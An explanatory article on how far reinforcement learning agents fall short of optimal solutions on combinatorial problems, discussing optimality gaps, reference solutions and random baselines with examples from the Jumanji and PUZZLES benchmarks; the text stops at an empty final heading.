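# How far reinforcement learning agents fall short of optimal solutions on combinatorial problems

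## Optimality gaps, reference solutions and random policies

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best arrangement among a finite number of possibilities that is far too large to check one by one. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest closed tour that visits each city in a set once. For 50 cities there are 49!/2 tours, about 3 × 10⁶². Planning delivery routes, scheduling jobs on machines and packing boxes into a container are similar problems. Most of them are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

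People have mostly hand-written the programs that solve combinatorial problems. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to solve them by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the choices that earned more. In *POMO*, Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020) give the usual reason, which is that learning from solved examples would require optimal answers, and these are hard to obtain, whereas any finished answer is easy to score and the score can serve as the reward.

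A tour length of 5.83 means little on its own, so benchmarks often compare the agent with both the best possible solution and a policy that picks valid moves at random. In *Jumanji*, a suite of 22 training environments, Bonnet, Luo and colleagues (2023) plot both references beside the agent's learning curve when they can determine the optimum. How good an agent looks depends a good deal on how researchers set these references.

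### Building a tour one city at a time

To apply reinforcement learning, one has to turn the problem into a sequence of decisions. *RL4CO* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a software library and benchmark covering 27 combinatorial problems, describes the general form. Each state contains the instance (one concrete case of the problem, here a particular set of city locations) and the partial solution so far. Each state also has a set of feasible actions, and a deterministic rule gives the next state for each action. The rewards add up to the negative of the quantity being minimized, so the solution with the highest total reward is the best one.

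In the travelling salesman problem, the state is the city coordinates, the cities visited so far and the current city. An action is the choice of the next city. The reward can be given after each leg, including the last leg home, as minus the length of that leg, or once at the end as minus the length of the whole tour. The total is the same if later rewards are not discounted.

A mask keeps the agent from visiting a city twice. The network introduced in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) gives each city a numerical preference at each step, and a standard function turns these preferences into probabilities. The mask sets the preference for every visited city to minus infinity, so its probability becomes exactly zero. Kool and colleagues also observe that the route already taken doesn't affect the remaining task, which is to find a short path from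 the current city through all the unvisited ones and back to the start.

Suppose four cities A, B, C and D lie in order around the corners of a unit square. An agent starting at A has three valid moves. If it takes the diagonal to C, it receives a reward of −1.41. If it then moves to B (−1), the mask leaves only D, across the other diagonal (−1.41), and the agent then returns to A (−1). The total is −4.83, compared with −4 for the optimal tour around the edge, which was no longer possible after the move to C.

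The masked random policy chooses uniformly among the valid cities at every step. On the square, it finds the edge tour a third of the time and a tour of length 4.83 otherwise, for an average length of 4.55. Every tour is equally likely under this policy because each corresponds to the same number of action sequences. As Kwon and colleagues point out, the same loop can start at any of its cities, and it can also run in either direction. In problems where the number of valid moves depends on earlier moves, choosing uniformly among moves no longer makes every solution equally likely.

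Masking also guarantees here that the agent produces a valid tour. Kool and colleagues warn that many practical problems have constraints that a simple mask cannot enforce, and on those problems an agent can get stuck without a valid solution.

### Measuring the distance

Write c for the agent's cost on an instance, r for the cost of the reference solution, and m for the average cost of the masked random policy. The optimality gap is the agent's excess cost as a percentage of the reference cost:

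optimality gap = 100% × (c − r) / r

The poor tour on the square has a gap of 0.83/4, or 20.7%. In maximisation problems, such as packing the most value into a bag, the numerator becomes r − c.

This gap has no upper limit, and it has no value at all for an answer that breaks the rules. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary ML-Based Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization*, use the primal gap instead:

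primal gap = |c − r| / max(|c|, |r|), or 1 if the answer is infeasible

When a positive objective is being minimized and the agent does worse than the reference, the primal gap equals g/(1 + g), where g is the optimality gap as a fraction. The two gaps are almost equal when g is small, but a tour twice as long as the reference has an optimality gap of 100% and a primal gap of 0.5. Counting failures as 1 allows averaging over all instances, but the average then mixes failures to find a valid solution with poor solution quality. A solver that finds the optimum on nine instances and nothing valid on the tenth has a mean primal gap of 0.1, and so does a solver whose solutions are always 11% above the optimum. Because the primal gap uses an absolute value, an answer that is better than the reference also gets a positive gap.

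The random-normalised score brings in the lower line. It is the share of the distance from the random policy to the reference that the agent covers:

score = (m − c) / (m − r)

Since m − c equals (m − r) − (c − r), this is the same as

score = 1 − (c − r) / (m − r)

and dividing both parts of the fraction by r gives

score = 1 − (agent's gap / random policy's gap)

Anyone who knows the random policy's gap can convert one measure into the other, provided that the agent's gap uses the same reference. A score of 1 means that the agent matches the reference, 0 means that it does only as well as random moves, and a negative score means that it does worse. On the square, random moves have a gap of 13.8%. An agent that always produces the 4.83 tour has a gap of 20.7%, so it scores 1 − 20.7/13.8 = −0.5.

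These formulas apply to single instances, but a benchmark has hundreds or thousands, and the overall gap can depend on how they are averaged. Suppose an agent's cost is 15 on an instance with an optimum of 10, and 101 on an instance with an optimum of 100. Its gaps are 50% and 1%, which average to 25.5%. Its average cost is 58 against an average optimum of 55, a gap of only 5.5%. This second figure is also an average of the individual gaps, but it weights each one by the instance's reference cost, so instances with high costs count for more. Berto and colleagues recommend averaging the gaps. The choice makes little difference when all instances have the same size and come from the same random generator, but it can change the result greatly on a mixed collection. Similarly, the conversion from gap to score holds for each instance and for total costs, but in general it does not convert an average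 gap into an average score.

### Where the reference comes from

Proving that a tour is optimal requires a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. Every city in a tour has two legs, which together are at least as long as the distances to its two nearest neighbours. A simple lower bound is therefore the sum of these distances over all cities, halved because each leg belongs to two cities. For the four corners of the square the bound is 4, which proves that the edge tour is optimal. Exact solvers such as Concorde, a specialised program for the travelling salesman problem, use much stronger bounds. They improve the best tour and raise the bound until the tour's length equals the bound. The gap to this proved optimum is the true gap. Kool and colleagues report that Concorde solved 10,000 instances with 50 cities in two minutes, running 32 at a time.

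On most other problems, and on much larger maps, nobody can prove a solution optimal in reasonable time. Kool and colleagues could not get optimal solutions for their vehicle routing instances beyond 20 customers, even with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. The usual substitute is the best-known solution, meaning the lowest-cost one that anyone has found. Its cost r is at or above the optimum, and because the gap equals c/r − 1, any excess in r makes the agent seem closer to optimal than it is. An agent 2% above a reference that is itself 3% above the optimum is 5.1% above the optimum.

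The gap can even be negative if the reference solution is not optimal. In *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, Afifi (2026) used the best of three runs of hybrid genetic search (HGS), a strong hand-designed method, as the reference on vehicle routing instances with 50 customers. A separate ten-second run of HGS had an average gap of −0.003% because the reference runs had missed slightly better solutions on some instances. Afifi had stated beforehand that the reference was not proven optimal.

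Berto and colleagues report a far larger negative gap on big vehicle routing instances for GLOP, a learned method that splits the customers into groups and then orders each group. Measured against LKH-3, another strong hand-designed solver, GLOP's gap is +1.1% with 1,000 customers, −0.3% with 2,000 and −22% with 7,000. The last figure is probably due to LKH-3 making too little progress in the roughly eight minutes it ran, rather than to the network overtaking classical methods. On instances with 10,000 customers, GLOP is 10.6% worse than the reference, which is HGS with four hours of computing. When the reference is a proved optimum, a negative gap can only come from a mistake, such as accepting an invalid answer or rounding distances in two different ways.

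Some papers define the gap so that it cannot be negative. Kool and colleagues measure gaps against the best average value among all the methods they compare, including their own. Their network was the best method tested on a version of vehicle routing that lets several vehicles share one customer's delivery, so its gap is 0.00%, but how far all the methods were from the optimum remains unknown.

A lower bound can also serve as the reference. Because it lies at or below the optimum, it can overstate the gap and make even a perfect agent appear to fall short. If the bound is 10% below the optimum, an optimal solution shows a gap of 11%. Measuring the gap to both a best-known solution and a lower bound is more informative than using either alone, since the true gap must lie between the two. For maximisation problems, an upper bound is used instead.

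Researchers can also build an instance backwards from a perfect solution, so that they know the optimum without solving anything. The generator in Jumanji's packing environment cuts a full container into boxes, so a packing that fills the container completely must exist. The optimality gap can then be calculated exactly for instances of any size. However, every instance built this way has a perfect solution, and real warehouse shipments seldom do, so a gap measured on these instances may not carry over to real shipments.

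### Fifty cities in a unit square

The most common test in this field uses 50 cities placed uniformly at random in a unit square. The average distance between two random points in the square is (2 + √2 + 5 ln(1 + √2))/15, or about 0.5214. A random tour has 50 legs, so its average length is 50 × 0.5214, or about 26.1.

Kwon and colleagues computed an average optimal tour length of 5.69 from more than 100,000 random samples. Kool and colleagues and Berto and colleagues both report 5.70, the average on a test set of 10,000 instances. Kwon and colleagues note that averages over 10,000 instances still fluctuate. The difference of 0.01 is nearly 0.2% of the tour length, while Berto and colleagues report gaps of 0.05% and less for agents that may try many tours and keep the best. Dividing an agent's average on one test set by an optimum from another would therefore introduce an error larger than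 those gaps.

With 5.69 as the reference, the random policy's gap is (26.07 − 5.69)/5.69, or 358%. Berto and colleagues trained an agent with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable city at each step, its tours averaged 5.83 in length, a gap of 2.22%. The agent's random-normalised score is 1 − 2.22/358, or 99.4%.

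The table compares this agent with some simpler methods that Kool and colleagues tested, and with their own network using greedy decoding. The nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest unvisited city. Random insertion takes the cities in random order and inserts each one into the growing loop where it adds the least length.

| Method | Average length | Optimality gap | Primal gap | Random-normalised score |
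|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked random policy | 26.07 | 358% | 0.78 | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 7.00 | 22.94% | 0.19 | 93.6% |
| Random insertion | 6.13 | 7.65% | 0.07 | 97.9% |
| A2C agent, greedy | 5.83 | 2.22% | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Kool and colleagues' network, greedy | 5.80 | 1.76% | 0.02 | 99.5% |
| Optimum | 5.70 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

In the last column, even the nearest-neighbour rule scores 93.6%, though it involves no learning and produces visibly clumsy tours. Random tours are so bad that almost any method that takes distance into account scores highly, and only the last few points of the scale separate mediocre methods from excellent ones. A high score therefore does not mean that the problem is solved.

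Scoring tours from 0% for random to 100% for optimal compresses optimality gaps more as the number of cities grows, because random tours lengthen in proportion to that number while optimal tours grow much more slowly. By the same calculation, the random gap is 172% for 20 cities and 572% for 100. The greedy gap of Kool and colleagues' network rises thirteenfold, from 0.34% at 20 cities to 4.53% at 100, but its score falls only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

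The optimality gap has its own weaknesses. It changes when a constant is added to every cost. If each of the 50 stops added one unit of unavoidable service cost, the A2C agent's gap would drop from 2.22% to 0.23% even though its tours were the same. The score would not change, because the constant cancels out of both differences. The gap is also more sensitive than the score to errors in the reference. A reference cost 1% too high would cut the agent's gap almost in half, to 1.2%, but would raise the score only from 99.4% to 99.7%.

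Both figures are averages, so neither shows how large the gaps are in the worst cases. Afifi addresses this by requiring solvers to meet a limit on the 95th percentile of their gaps as well as on the mean. On vehicle routing with 50 customers, one network had a mean gap of 1.78% but needed a tolerance of 3.49% to pass once the tail and the sampling uncertainty were included. A short run of HGS had a similar mean gap, 1.96%, but needed a tolerance of 4.34%.

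### Problems on which random choice does well

A random policy scores far from the optimum on the travelling salesman problem, but this isn't true of every problem. In MAX-3SAT, the task is to set true-or-false variables so that as many clauses as possible are true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or y or not z". If the three variables in each clause are distinct, exactly one of their eight possible settings makes the clause false. Setting the variables by coin toss therefore satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, and adding up these probabilities gives an average of 7/8 of all clauses satisfied, whatever the formula.

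In the late 1990s the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that this is, in one sense, as good as it gets. For any fixed fraction above 7/8, guaranteeing that fraction is NP-hard, even on formulas that some setting satisfies completely. Unless P equals NP, then, no fast algorithm can promise more in the worst case than coin tosses deliver on average. (The theorem is about guarantees over all formulas. On many particular formulas, practical programs do far better.)

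On a formula that can be fully satisfied, the random policy falls 12.5% short of the optimum, so an agent with a gap of 2.22% would score 1 − 2.22/12.5, or 82%. The same gap gave a score of 99.4% on the 50-city problem. Random-normalised scores are therefore weak evidence of which problem an agent handles better.

The random baseline also depends on how the actions are designed. Random insertion and the masked random policy both choose the next city at random, but random insertion has a gap of only 7.65%, compared with 358% for the masked random policy, because it puts each city where it adds the least length to the tour. If an environment's actions were insertions, its random policy would be much stronger, and an agent would get a lower score for the same tours.

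### Other meanings of "optimality gap" and "baseline"

"Optimality gap" has a separate meaning in the statistics of reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend a measure of that name for summarising results over many tasks and training runs. It uses normalised scores, which on Atari video games typically put a random agent at 0 and an average human at 1. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, normally 1.0, with runs above the target counted as having just met it. An agent that scores 3.0 and 0.4 on two games has a mean of 1.7 but an optimality gap of 0.3, because the high score on one game does not offset the shortfall on the other. Researchers set the target at whatever level they consider good enough, so they don't need to know the best possible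 score. On Atari, a gap of zero would mean that the agent scored at least as well as an average human in every run on every game.

For the 50-city agent's average score, this measure gives a shortfall of 0.006, while the percentage gap is 2.22%. Bonnet and colleagues use the term in another way, to mean the plain difference between the agent's reward and the optimal reward. For this agent, that difference would be 0.13 units of tour length.

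"Baseline" is also ambiguous. It often means a method to compare against, and Berto and colleagues say their library contains 23 baselines in roughly that sense. The word has a different meaning when training agents. REINFORCE, a common training rule, has the agent build a tour of length L and then adjusts the probability of the choices behind it in proportion to L − b. Here b is the baseline, an estimate of how long a tour on that particular map should be. The choices become less likely if the tour was longer than b and more likely if it was shorter. As long as b does not depend on the choices being evaluated, subtracting it leaves the average adjustment unchanged and can make training much less noisy.

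Such a baseline affects how close the agent gets to the optimum, although it is neither a reference solution nor a random policy. Berto and colleagues trained agents on 50-city problems for the same number of steps, varying mainly how b was computed. A2C, in which a network learns to predict the outcome, ended with the 2.22% gap used in the worked example. Kool and colleagues' baseline, the length of the greedy tour from the best network so far, gave a gap of 1.41%. Kwon and colleagues' baseline, an average over tours from different starting cities, gave 0.89%. The best result, 0.47%, came from a variant that averages over rotated and mirrored copies of the map. The largest of these gaps is almost five times the smallest, yet all four agents score between 99.4% and 99.9% on the random-normalised scale.

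## The Jumanji suite: 22 environments with a random line and an optimal line

Bonnet and colleagues, most of them at the AI company InstaDeep, presented Jumanji at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They trained one simple type of agent on each of the 22 environments and plotted its progress alongside the random and optimal lines. They sorted the environments into 11 routing problems, 5 packing problems and 6 logic games. These categories are loose, since routing includes Snake and Pac-Man as well as the travelling salesman problem, and packing includes job-shop scheduling and Tetris. In Tetris and some other games, chance continues to affect play after the first move, so the optimum is the best possible average score rather than the score of a single best solution.

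### What an environment specifies

An environment is the program that the agent acts on. It defines what the agent observes, which actions are valid, how each action changes the state, what reward follows, and when the attempt ends. A separate component, the generator, creates the instances, so researchers can change the instances without changing the rules, for example by replacing evenly spread cities with clustered ones.

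Training an agent can take hundreds of millions of steps, so speed matters. Often the environment runs on an ordinary processor and the neural network on a graphics chip, and they must exchange data at every step. Jumanji's environments use JAX, a numerical library that compiles array calculations for graphics chips and TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Thousands of copies of an environment can then run in parallel on the same chip as the network. When Bonnet and colleagues moved the parts of the training loop onto a graphics chip one at a time, moving the environment produced most of the speed gain.

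This wastes computation because a chip of this kind applies the same operation to the whole batch. If there are 18 ways to turn a Rubik's Cube, the chip computes all 18 for every cube and keeps only the one the agent chose.

### The agent and its three loss terms

The agent learns by advantage actor-critic (A2C). Its network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onwards. The advantage A is the amount by which the outcome beats that prediction. Training lowers a weighted sum of three terms:

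loss = −A log π + w₁A² − w₂H

Here π is the probability the actor assigned to the chosen action, H is the entropy of the actor's action probabilities, and w₁ and w₂ are weights.

The first term trains the actor as REINFORCE does, with the critic's prediction as the baseline, so actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely. The second term is the square of the critic's error, so lowering it makes the predictions more accurate. The third term rewards the agent for spreading probability across its valid moves, which H measures. With three valid moves, H is 1.10 if they are equally likely but only 0.11 if one has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. Without this term, an agent can settle on a mediocre strategy early and stop trying alternatives.

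Bonnet and colleagues designed a separate network for each environment so that irrelevant details would not affect its choices. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, their network treats all numberings of the cities alike, because renumbering them doesn't change the task. They trained each agent with three different random seeds. The plots show the median of the three runs, with a shaded band from the worst to the best.

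### Where the optimal lines come from

The paper gives an optimal value, or a source for one, for nine of the 22 environments. Six are perfect scores that follow from the rules or from how the generator works. The other three come from Kwon and colleagues.

| Environment | Optimal value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | All pairs connected | Perfect score |
| Rubik's Cube | All cubes solved | Perfect score |
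| Sudoku | All grids solved | Perfect score |
| Sliding tile puzzle | All tiles in place | Perfect score |
| BinPack | Container completely full | Planted optimum |
| Snake | 143 fruits | Snake fills the board |
| Travelling salesman | 3.83 (20 cities) or 5.69 (50 cities) | Exact solver (Concorde) |
| Vehicle routing | 6.12 (20 customers) | Heuristic solver (LKH-3) |
| Knapsack | 20.127 (50 items) | Exact method (dynamic programming) |

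The maximum score in Snake is 143 because the board has 12 × 12 cells and the snake starts in one of them, growing by one cell with each fruit. Given enough steps, a snake can reach this score by following a fixed loop through all the cells, because it then never runs into itself. For the Rubik's Cube, the generator applies random turns to a solved cube, so undoing them in reverse order always solves it.

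The optimal line is less clear-cut for Connector, a wiring puzzle on a grid in which each start point needs a path to its own target and no paths may cross. According to the paper, the generator places these points uniformly at random. Some boards would then have no complete solution. For example, if the endpoints of two pairs alternate around the edge of the grid, any path that joins the first pair cuts off the second. On such boards the perfect score is only an upper bound, and part of an agent's apparent gap would be unavoidable.

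The borrowed optimal line for the travelling salesman problem depends on the number of cities. InstaDeep's documentation page *Traveling Salesman Problem (TSP) Environment* gives a default of 20, but an appendix to the Jumanji paper gives 50 for the agent in the plot. Kwon and colleagues obtained the optimal values for both sizes with Concorde, so the line would be a true optimum at either size.

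The vehicle routing line has not been proved optimal, although Jumanji's plots present it as optimal performance. In this problem, a vehicle with limited capacity serves all the customers and returns to the depot to reload. InstaDeep's *Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem (CVRP) Environment* has 20 customers by default, and the line's value for that size comes from Kwon and colleagues, who obtained 6.12 with LKH-3. They measure their own gaps against LKH-3 because, they explain, no algorithm could solve 10,000 such instances to optimality in reasonable time.

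The error from treating LKH-3's solutions as optimal is probably small. Kool and colleagues obtained optimal solutions for 20 customers, and LKH-3's solutions to their instances averaged 0.58% above the optimum. That difference hardly matters for an agent that is several percent off, but it matters more for Kwon and colleagues' best agent, which came within 0.21% of LKH-3. If LKH-3 was as far from the optimum on their instances, the agent's true gap was about 0.8%.

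### Environments without a stated optimum

The paper gives no optimal value for the other 13 environments: 2048, graph colouring, Minesweeper, FlatPack, job-shop scheduling, Tetris, Cleaner, Maze, MMST (connecting groups of nodes in a network), vehicle routing with several vehicles, Pac-Man, Robot Warehouse and Sokoban. On these, the plots can show that the agent beats random moves, and researchers can compare two agents, but the distance to the best possible score remains unknown.

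In some cases a reference would be easy to add. The default graph-colouring instances have only 20 nodes, so an exact solver could find the smallest number of colours for each one. FlatPack's instances are always solvable, so the optimum is a full grid. For Minesweeper, the average score has an upper bound of 81 points. The board has 90 safe squares worth one point each, but the generator places the ten mines before the first move, so even a perfect player hits one on that move in a tenth of games.

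Job-shop scheduling is harder. Each job is a sequence of operations, each of which needs a particular machine for a certain time. The goal is to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. In InstaDeep's *JobShop Environment*, the default instances have 20 jobs, 10 machines, up to 8 operations per job and up to 6 time steps per operation. At each step the agent assigns a job to every free machine or leaves the machine idle, since waiting for a more urgent job can sometimes shorten the schedule. The reward is −1 per time step, so the total is minus the makespan, to within one step. According to InstaDeep's *JobShop (Environment)*, the default generator produces random instances. Their optimal makespans are not known, but the total work of the busiest machine and the total length of the longest job are both lower bounds.

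The random line is also hard to interpret here. If all machines are idle at once, the attempt ends with a penalty of 20 × 8 × 6 = 960 points. The mask allows a machine to wait even when a job is available, so if only one operation remains and nothing is running, the random policy waits half the time and incurs the penalty. A typical schedule loses far fewer points. Even if every job had eight operations of the maximum length, ten evenly loaded machines would have only 96 steps of work each. A random policy that triggered the penalty in one attempt out of ten would lose an average of 96 points per attempt to it. An agent could therefore rise well above the random line by learning not to leave every machine idle, without producing good schedules.

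### What the learning curves show

Bonnet and colleagues report that their agent improves on the random policy but that "optimality gaps remain in most environments". They take these gaps as a sign of how hard combinatorial problems are. The claim about "most" environments is hard to check because the paper states an optimum for fewer than half of them.

The paper also gives no table of final scores for the 22 environments, and the code repository does not list any either. InstaDeep has released trained agents, but the page for the vehicle routing agent contains only instructions for loading and running it. Readers who want the gap for a particular environment have to read it off the plot or run the agent again. The differences that matter in routing are often below 1%, too small to read reliably from a small plot with the random policy on the same axis.

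### Harder versions of Connector and the Rubik's Cube

Bonnet and colleagues made three environments harder and trained a new agent for each setting. In BinPack, the share of the container filled fell from 99.3% with 10 items to 87.0% with 30. The drops were larger in Connector and the Rubik's Cube.

In Connector, the agent connected 98.3% of pairs on a 10 × 10 grid with 2 pairs and 88.5% on the same grid with 10 pairs. It connected 85.5% on a 12 × 12 grid with 12 pairs and 78.5% on a 14 × 14 grid with 14 pairs, which leaves an average of three pairs unconnected per board on the largest grid. The generator used in these tests places each target at the end of a random walk from its start, so all pairs can always be connected and the shortfall is entirely due to the agent.

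The 88.5% score includes credit for partly solved boards. The agent could reach it without completing any board if it left one or two pairs unconnected on each. The score also does not measure path length, although the reward includes a small penalty for every step in which a pair is still unconnected.

In the Rubik's Cube environment, the reward is 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise. InstaDeep lists six faces and three directions of turn for each movable layer, which gives 18 possible actions on the standard cube and 36 on the 4 × 4 × 4 version. The table shows the share of cubes the agent solved, according to Bonnet and colleagues, and the number of possible turn sequences of the same length as the scramble.

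| Cube | Scrambling turns | Turn sequences of that length | Cubes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 | 5,832 | 98.7% |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 3 | 46,656 | 82.9% |
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 5 | 1.9 million | 83.8% |
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 7 | 612 million | 21.3% |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 5 | 60 million | 0.0% |
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 9 | 198 billion | 0.0% |

In the last two settings the agent failed to learn at all, probably because of the reward. Every attempt earns 0 until the agent solves a cube by accident, so until then the reward doesn't distinguish good turns from bad ones. Accidental solutions also become rarer as scrambles get longer.

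The agent solved some 3 × 3 × 3 cubes scrambled with seven turns but no 4 × 4 × 4 cubes scrambled with five, although the larger cube had only a tenth as many possible sequences. The number of sequences therefore can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that random turns often merge or cancel. If the generator picks each turn independently, about two thirds of the seven-turn scrambles on the smaller cube contain two successive turns of the same face, while under a third of the five-turn scrambles on the larger cube contain two successive turns of the same layer. Scrambles shortened this way are easier and could give the agent its first rewards.

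The reference for the Rubik's Cube is exact and attainable, so the gap is real, but it reflects the limits of this particular agent. Bonnet and colleagues fed the cube to a plain network as a flat list of stickers, and they say a design that respected the cube's symmetries would probably do better. In 2019, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine published DeepCubeA, which solved all of its fully scrambled test cubes by combining search with a learned estimate of the distance to the solved state.

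### More hardware for the same agent

Bonnet and colleagues also measured how long the agent needed to connect 92% of the pairs in Connector on different numbers of TPU cores.

| TPU cores | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to reach 92% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The main text of the paper gives slightly different times, 11.5 hours for 8 cores and 1.5 hours for 128. The researchers' figures don't fit well with their description of the scaling as approximately linear. Going from 8 to 16 cores cut the time to a third, but cutting it to a third again took eight times as many cores.

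Each run had the same budget of about 255 million steps, so the test shows how quickly the agent reaches a given level, not whether more experience would close the remaining gap. The 92% on the default Connector is a little puzzling, because an agent trained on the same size, a 10 × 10 grid with 10 pairs, finished at only 88.5% in the difficulty tests. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the training settings or the generator. Either way, the size of a problem alone doesn't determine the gap.

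### One generator against four

The last experiment changes the training instances. Bonnet and colleagues trained one travelling salesman agent only on uniformly random cities and a second on four kinds of map: uniform, clustered, squeezed towards a line, and pushed away from a central point. They tested both on cities from a collection of 102 chip layouts, where a "city" is a point on a circuit. Each layout has between 131 and 744,710 points, and the researchers drew 50 at random from each layout ten times, which gave 1,020 test instances.

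The agent trained with one generator produced tours averaging 6.090 (±0.029) in length, and the agent trained with four averaged 5.815 (±0.025). On uniform maps, the two agents did not differ significantly, so the broader training helped on unfamiliar maps without noticeably worsening results on familiar ones.

Bonnet and colleagues report no optimum for the chip instances, so the exact gaps are unknown. The value of 5.69 for 50 uniformly random cities can't be used instead, because points from chip layouts have a different average tour length. The second agent's valid tours average 5.815, so the average optimum can't be higher than that, and the first agent's gap in average length must be at least 4.7%. The second agent could be almost optimal or still far off. Solving 1,020 instances of this size with Concorde would have settled this in about 12 seconds, at the speed Kool and colleagues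 report.

The instance sizes are also uncertain. The main text describes an environment with 50 cities, but according to the appendix, the agents in this experiment trained on 20. If so, the test combined unfamiliar layouts with larger instances, and either could explain part of the first agent's shortfall.

### A simple agent on default-sized problems

All of these results come from one basic algorithm. Bonnet and colleagues call the agent in the repository "vanilla" and intend it as an example for others to build on. Training times in the main benchmark ranged from 10 minutes for the knapsack problem to 48 hours for FlatPack, with job-shop scheduling taking 20 minutes. Three runs are also too few to show much about how results vary between runs. If runs differ only by chance, a fourth has a 50% probability of falling outside the range of the first three.

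For the three problems with borrowed references, Kwon and colleagues' paper also reports results from stronger agents, published three years before the suite appeared. With a single greedy solution per instance, their agent was 0.12% above the optimum with 20 cities, 3.72% above LKH-3 with 20 vehicle routing customers, and 0.65% below the optimum with 50 knapsack items. Building many solutions and keeping the best reduced all three gaps to about 0.2% or less. Their network and Jumanji's networks for these tasks share a basic design by Kool and colleagues, so the architecture is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Any larger gaps in Jumanji's plots for these problems reflect the training method and the effort spent on it.

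The default settings can also make the agent look closer to optimal than it would on the full problem. The benchmark uses a partly scrambled Rubik's Cube and "very easy" Sudoku grids, although the suite contains full versions of both.

Later scores may not be comparable with the 2023 curves if an environment's version number has changed, because the developers raise it whenever a change might affect learning. EnvPool, a library of fast environments that now includes the Jumanji tasks, lists newer versions of Pac-Man and graph colouring than those in the paper.

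## The PUZZLES benchmark: trained agents that do worse than random moves

Jumanji's agent generally improved on random moves, but trained agents often did worse than random moves on *PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of small logic puzzles. *PUZZLES* adapts 40 puzzles from a free collection by the programmer Simon Tatham, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and Fifteen, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Users can adjust the puzzles' size and difficulty.

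The agent plays by keyboard and has five or six actions in most puzzles, typically four arrow keys that move a cursor and one or two keys that change the selected square. It gets a positive reward for solving the puzzle and a negative reward for failing irreversibly, which is possible in only a few puzzles, such as Minesweeper. Partial progress earns no reward by default, as with Jumanji's Rubik's Cube. Estermann and colleagues stopped each episode (one attempt at one puzzle) after 10,000 steps, with a reward of 0 if the puzzle was still unsolved.

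The PUZZLES researchers trained eight algorithms with default settings, using five random seeds for each, and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes per puzzle. Where possible, they chose puzzles small enough that random moves sometimes solve them, such as Fifteen on a 2 × 2 grid.

### Results on the smallest puzzles

PPO and TRPO are actor-critic methods, like A2C, but they limit how much each update can change the policy. Recurrent PPO adds a memory. DQN and QR-DQN estimate how much reward will follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. DreamerV3 and MuZero also learn a model of how actions change the puzzle.

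| Policy | Average steps, solved episodes only | Episodes solved, as published | Episodes solved, counting blanks as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,984 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| TRPO | 1,773 | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| DQN | 1,999 | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| DreamerV3 | 1,334 | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| PPO | 1,604 | 61.6% | 56.7% |
| Recurrent PPO | 2,342 | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| QR-DQN | 2,754 | 56.0% | 44.2% |
| A2C | 2,743 | 54.8% | 51.9% |
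| MuZero | 1,808 | 16.0% | 13.9% |

These averages cover 38 settings, made up of the smallest versions of 35 puzzles and larger versions of three of them. Neither the agents nor the random policy solved any of the other five puzzles (Loopy, Pearl, Pegs, Solo and Unruly). The published averages skip puzzles that an agent never solved, because those entries are blank. The last column corrects for this. PPO's published 61.6% leaves out three puzzles it never solved, including Guess, which the random policy solved 73.4% of the time.

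Estermann and colleagues conclude that A2C, recurrent PPO, DQN and QR-DQN do worse than random moves. This matches the step counts, but DQN differs from random moves by only 15 steps, far less than the variation between its runs. All eight agents solve a smaller share of episodes than random moves do.

The random policy succeeds largely because the step limit is generous. On Black Box, where the player locates hidden balls by firing lasers, it solved 99.2% of episodes but took 2,206 steps on average. If every step has the same chance of finishing the puzzle, a limit of 500 steps would cut its success rate to about 21%. DreamerV3 solved every episode, taking 32 steps on average, so the lower limit would hardly affect it.

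DreamerV3's results varied widely between puzzles, which its average does not show. On 14 puzzles it solved at least 99.9% of episodes in few steps. On others it did far worse than random moves, solving 8.0% of Flip episodes compared with 88.9% for random moves, and 22.5% of Cube episodes compared with 66.9%.

### Averages over solved episodes only

The paper's main measure is average length, which leaves out failures, so an agent can improve its average by failing on hard puzzles. Suppose a test has five easy puzzles and five hard ones. Agent A solves the easy ones in 100 steps each and the hard ones in 3,000, for an average of 1,550. Agent B takes 200 steps on each easy puzzle and never solves a hard one, so its average is 200. B appears almost eight times as efficient, though it does worse on every puzzle. If each failure counts as 10,000 steps, A still averages 1,550 but B averages 5,100.

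MuZero's results show the same effect. It averaged fewer steps than the random policy (1,808 versus 1,984) but solved only 16.0% of episodes. On Black Box, it averaged 46 steps only because it solved just one episode in a thousand.

Counting every unsolved episode as 10,000 steps also changes the order of the better agents. Over the 38 settings, TRPO then averages roughly 3,600 steps, the random policy 3,900 and DreamerV3 4,000, so DreamerV3 falls from best in the published step counts to worse than random. The penalty is somewhat arbitrary, since a lower limit would favour DreamerV3, but reporting only the successful episodes does not penalise failure at all.

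### An "optimal" figure that agents can beat

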